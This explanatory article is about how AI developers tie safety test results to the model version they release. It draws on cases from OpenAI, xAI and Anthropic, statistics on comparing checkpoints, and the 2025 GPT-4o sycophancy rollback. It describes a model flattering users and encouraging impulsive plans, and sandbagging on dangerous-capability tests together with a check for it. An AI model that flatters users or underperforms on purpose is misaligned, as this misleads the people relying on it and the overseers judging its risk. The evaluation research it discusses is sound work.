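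The company could stop training on June 1 and wait, but it would lose a month, and the tests often give it reasons to change the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how specialists tested for harmful answers throughout fine-tuning and passed their findings to the fine-tuning team, which improved later versions. Once a fix works, the test result that prompted it no longer applies to the current model.

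### Five steps before release

A developer can keep its results and versions matched in five steps:

1. Identify every checkpoint it tests, along with the settings it used.
2. Record which checkpoint produced each result.
3. List everything that changed between that checkpoint and the release candidate, the version it intends to release.
4. Run a screening set on the release candidate and compare the results with those of the tested checkpoint.
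5. State which tests it did not repeat, and why.

A hash of the weight files identifies the tested model better than a product name does, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The record should also include the number format, system prompt, tools and filters, since the same model can behave differently in different setups. On Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4 percent of the time through the company's API and 60.2 percent of the time on claude.ai, where a system prompt tells it to treat different viewpoints evenly.

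The second step should include outside testers, who often receive a model weeks before its release. The third should include compression, merging and new filters as well as further training. If the fourth step reveals a significant change in an area, that area needs full tests.

The table shows what such a record might look like for the pharmaceutical company. Checkpoint A is its fine-tuned model on a Monday, B is the same model after two more days of training on lab reports, and C is the 8-bit copy of B that the company plans to sell.

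| Result | Version tested | Later changes | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology capability | A copy of A that doesn't refuse | Two days of training; compression | Repeat the decisive questions on a copy of C that doesn't refuse |
| Refusals | A | Two days of training; compression | Repeat in full on C |
| General behaviour | B | Compression | Short check on C |
| Cybersecurity capability | OpenAI's near-final versions of gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's last changes; all of the company's own | Rely on OpenAI's result and say that nobody repeated it |

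The last row is acceptable because OpenAI tried hard to train a model for hacking and achieved very little. Without the record, a customer might think the company had run the cybersecurity tests on its own product.

### Results from a near-final checkpoint

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, readers of the system card noticed that o1 often scored worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had tested for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the released model. OpenAI had in effect treated those results as good enough for the release.

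thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, called this unacceptable. He had written a whole draft about the card before he realised that many of the results came from another version. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. The tested checkpoint had become easier to manipulate on StrongReject, a benchmark of known tricks for getting around refusals, and nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had fixed this before release.

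Roon's defence was that these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show how capable it is. But a developer can't certify a model by testing a weaker one unless it knows roughly how much weaker. Suppose the tested checkpoint scores S, the danger threshold is T, and later training adds g to the score. The finding holds only if

S + g < T

If S = 40 and T = 70, later training could add nearly 30 points without changing the conclusion, but if S = 65, a gain of five would change it. OpenAI could have estimated g by running a few of the tests on both versions.

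The conclusion may still have been right. thezvi would have been surprised if the final o1 had reached "High" in any category. He objected to the process because the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to misclassify a later model that did reach "High". He also pointed out that a release decision needs an upper bound on risk, and tests give only a lower bound. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further.

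The following year, xAI was more open about a similar choice. According to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran all the evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". That covers the second of the five steps, but xAI didn't say what had changed after that checkpoint or whether it had repeated any tests.

How much this matters depends on the test. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast's dangerous capabilities were approaching those of its larger model, Grok 4, but were still lower. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, Grok 4 Fast solved 30 percent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives Grok 4's score as 43 percent, so the last stage of training is unlikely to have closed the gap. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, however, Grok 4 Fast scored 54.5 percent and Grok 4 about 55 percent. If xAI used the same questions for both models, a tiny late improvement could have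 brought Grok 4 Fast level with Grok 4.

For Grok 4.20, released in 2026, xAI reported results from the final deployed checkpoint unless it said otherwise. But it gave outside evaluators an early snapshot, on which they tested refusals and looked for deception and scheming. Outside tests are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's word, but here readers have to trust xAI that the early snapshot behaved like the final checkpoint. xAI could have reduced this reliance on its word by letting the evaluators rerun a small part of their tests on the release candidate.

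A developer can test the same checkpoint it releases and still miss some of the ways people will use it. People can use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI ran its dangerous-capability tests only on the single agent. Running several agents takes more computation, which could raise some scores, as with the "pro" versions of OpenAI's models. xAI ran several behaviour tests in both modes. On requests that used a known trick, the single agent broke the safety policy 1 percent of the time and the group of agents 2 percent.

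By late 2025, testing the released version was common among the largest developers but far from universal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies and reported that the final round of safety tests used the released version for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did not report this for the models from Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Even for the first four models, the finding covers only the final round, so some published results may come from earlier versions.

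### Testing several snapshots and combining the results

Anthropic tests a model repeatedly during training. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested snapshots of three kinds:

- versions that had been through broad safety training
- helpful-only versions
- the final release candidates

It generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot, with and without extended reasoning where possible. Some snapshots did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, and others did better on hacking or working autonomously. Training therefore doesn't raise every dangerous capability at the same rate, and the last snapshot isn't necessarily the most capable at everything.

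As a precaution, Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its report to the people who decided which safeguards the models needed, so they could see the highest score in each field even if the release candidate had scored lower. This protects against the release candidate scoring low by chance, and against users later restoring an ability that the final training had only hidden.

The highest score among several snapshots also tends to overstate the model's true ability. If five snapshots each attempt a hacking task ten times, and each has a true success rate of 30 percent, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will succeed six times or more. Overestimating ability is usually the safer error when deciding on safeguards. But the best biology score and the best hacking score may come from different snapshots, so together they may not describe any actual model. The system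 card avoids this problem by presenting results from the final, deployed model unless it states otherwise.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, describes nearly the same practice. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. Unless otherwise stated, the published results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place.

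Scores from earlier snapshots can expose a faulty test. If three successive snapshots score 40, 48 and 55 percent and the release candidate scores 42, the model may have started refusing the questions or the testing software may be faulty. A developer that had tested only the release candidate would have no reason to doubt its score. But the 2026 description doesn't repeat the promise to compile every snapshot's score for the decision. It would be better to keep that promise, because it leaves less room for judgment when an earlier snapshot scored above a threshold and the release candidate fell just below it.

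Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. That version was well short of the ability this would take, and the fully trained version refused the tasks.

A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, so a developer that uses its scores is applying one version's results to another. If the developer made the helpful-only version in May and kept training the main model until July, the release candidate may have abilities that the helpful-only version lacks. The developer can check by giving both versions ordinary biology questions that neither would refuse. If the release candidate does clearly better, the helpful-only version's score on dangerous biology is probably too low, and the developer should make a new helpful-only version from the release candidate.

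A model might also do badly on a dangerous-capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model then searched these for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted answers.

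Mixing versions in the sample covers more of training but leaves less data on the model people will use. If the sample was split evenly, about 250 transcripts came from the final snapshot. If that snapshot had sandbagged in 1 percent of its tests, there would be an 8 percent chance that the sample contained no examples of that snapshot sandbagging (0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A developer can easily fix this by sampling more transcripts from the final snapshot.

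### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The fourth step, comparing the release candidate with an earlier checkpoint, requires enough attempts to detect a difference that matters. Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, show how many attempts this can take.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to its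 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The success rate had doubled, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. In that case, the nine successes would be scattered at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, and in 31,060 of them the older checkpoint gets three or fewer. That is 18.5 percent. Doubling it to include equally large gaps in the other direction gives

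p ≈ 0.37

Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant, so these results are nowhere near that standard.

A 95 percent confidence interval for the newer checkpoint's advantage runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a slight decline, no change or a very large improvement. They do not show that the checkpoints are equivalent. A developer that ran this comparison could truthfully report "no significant difference" but would have no basis for reusing the older checkpoint's assessment.

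Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, combining the results from both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. That is lower than the p-value for either network alone, but still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

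Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the later "April" version much stronger than the "early" one. It says only the April version went to Anthropic's partners. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished AISI's first network in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

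According to Epoch AI, this explains part of the public argument about whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. Some people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were looking at results from the early version, and others were looking at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. By this account, AISI's first result came from a weaker version than the partners received, and anyone who used that result to decide how well to protect the model would have underestimated the risk.

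### How many attempts a comparison needs

The number of attempts depends on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent, with the usual limit of 0.05 on p, each version needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.3² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the limit on p, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. A correction that brings the result closer to Fisher's test raises the number to about 49. With ten attempts each, most real differences of this size would go unnoticed.

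Showing that two versions are nearly the same takes a different calculation. The developer first chooses the largest difference it would accept, then collects enough data to rule out anything larger in either direction. The table uses an assumed success rate of 30 percent for the older version and, in the last two rows, for the newer version too.

| What the developer wants to show | Attempts needed per version |
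|---|---|
| The rate has risen to 60 percent | 42 |
| The rate has risen to 45 percent | 163 |
| The rate has risen to 40 percent | 356 |
| The two rates are within 20 points of each other | 90 |
| The two rates are within 10 points of each other | 360 |

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 360 attempts could use 36 billion tokens for each version. Hardly any developer will pay for that every time a checkpoint changes. Anyone who claims that two checkpoints are equally capable of long cyberattacks should therefore report the number of attempts and the smallest difference those attempts could have detected. If the developer can't afford enough attempts, it should assume that the newer version may be considerably more capable and check whether the safety margin would still be large enough.

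Testers can get more information from each attempt by counting completed steps, which distinguishes an attempt that reaches step 31 from one that stops at step 5, although both count as failures. They can also give both versions the same tasks and look only at those where the results differ. For example, if the older version solves 120 of 200 tasks and the newer one solves 130, the difference is inconclusive when the results are treated as two separate samples (p ≈ 0.3). But if the newer version solved 15 tasks that the older one failed and failed only 5 that the older one solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. CAPA uses the same kind of information to measure how closely two versions agree.

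Refusals are much easier to compare, because a developer can ask thousands of questions and grade the answers automatically. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 tens of thousands of prompts, including many harmful requests. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of the harmful requests (± 0.30) and Sonnet 3.7 to 98.96 percent (± 0.22). If those margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, the difference is 0.53 points, give or take about 0.37, and is probably real. A difference of 30 points between two sets of ten cyberattacks can be weaker evidence, because the sets are so small.

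Developers therefore have little excuse for reporting refusal results from an outdated checkpoint. Long capability tests are harder to repeat, so developers have better reason to rely on older results for those tests, provided they give the date and version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can test exactly the version it releases and still miss a serious problem, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI considered this a safety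 problem, partly because people were using ChatGPT for very personal advice. About 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested many small training changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, so it combined them. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes separately therefore can't replace testing the combination, and the same applies to a model made by merging two others.

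The combined version went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| Hands-on use by experts | Whether the model's behaviour seems right | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
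| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of those checks. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

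Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had set this rule without testing whether each new version followed it. A developer can avoid this by checking that its screening set includes a test for each of its rules.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval and then measured whether users approved. A model that had learned to flatter people would pass such a test because of its flattery. The expert testers' doubts came from a different kind of evidence and should have counted for more. OpenAI went with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

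By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal and found differences that might explain the flattery. Those differences are weak evidence that the prompt caused the problem, because OpenAI had changed the prompt to suppress the behaviour. With a public record of each prompt and checkpoint, outsiders could have separated the effects of the prompt from those of the model.

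OpenAI could undo the update quickly because it had kept the earlier version and ran the model on its own servers. Developers of open models can't undo an update this way.

### What OpenAI changed

After the reversal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It said it would run a trial phase with volunteers before some releases, broaden its automatic tests, improve its user trials, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

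The most useful of these is the willingness to stop a launch on imperfect evidence. A test for sycophancy should catch the same failure next time, but the next failure may be one that nobody has written a test for. Experienced testers who use the model freely may notice something odd before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI seems to have acted more cautiously in 2026, when it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests.

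OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, that would rule out reusing any earlier test results, which is impractical for a company that updates its models every few weeks. The case supports a narrower rule that developers should run new tests of whatever an update is likely to affect. This update gave no obvious reason to repeat GPT-4o's tests for biological weapons, but it changed the rewards that shape the model's behaviour, so OpenAI had good reason to run new and varied tests of that behaviour.

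### New evidence about an unchanged model

An assessment can also become outdated after release even if the model doesn't change. In Claude Opus 5's system card of July 24, 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways to be very low. In its Risk Report the following month, Anthropic raised its estimate to low because recently disclosed incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its earlier view.

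Comparing checkpoints wouldn't have revealed this, because the new information was about incidents rather than new weights. A developer that inherits an assessment should therefore record the date of the risk judgment as well as the version tested, and check whether the original developer has since revised the judgment.
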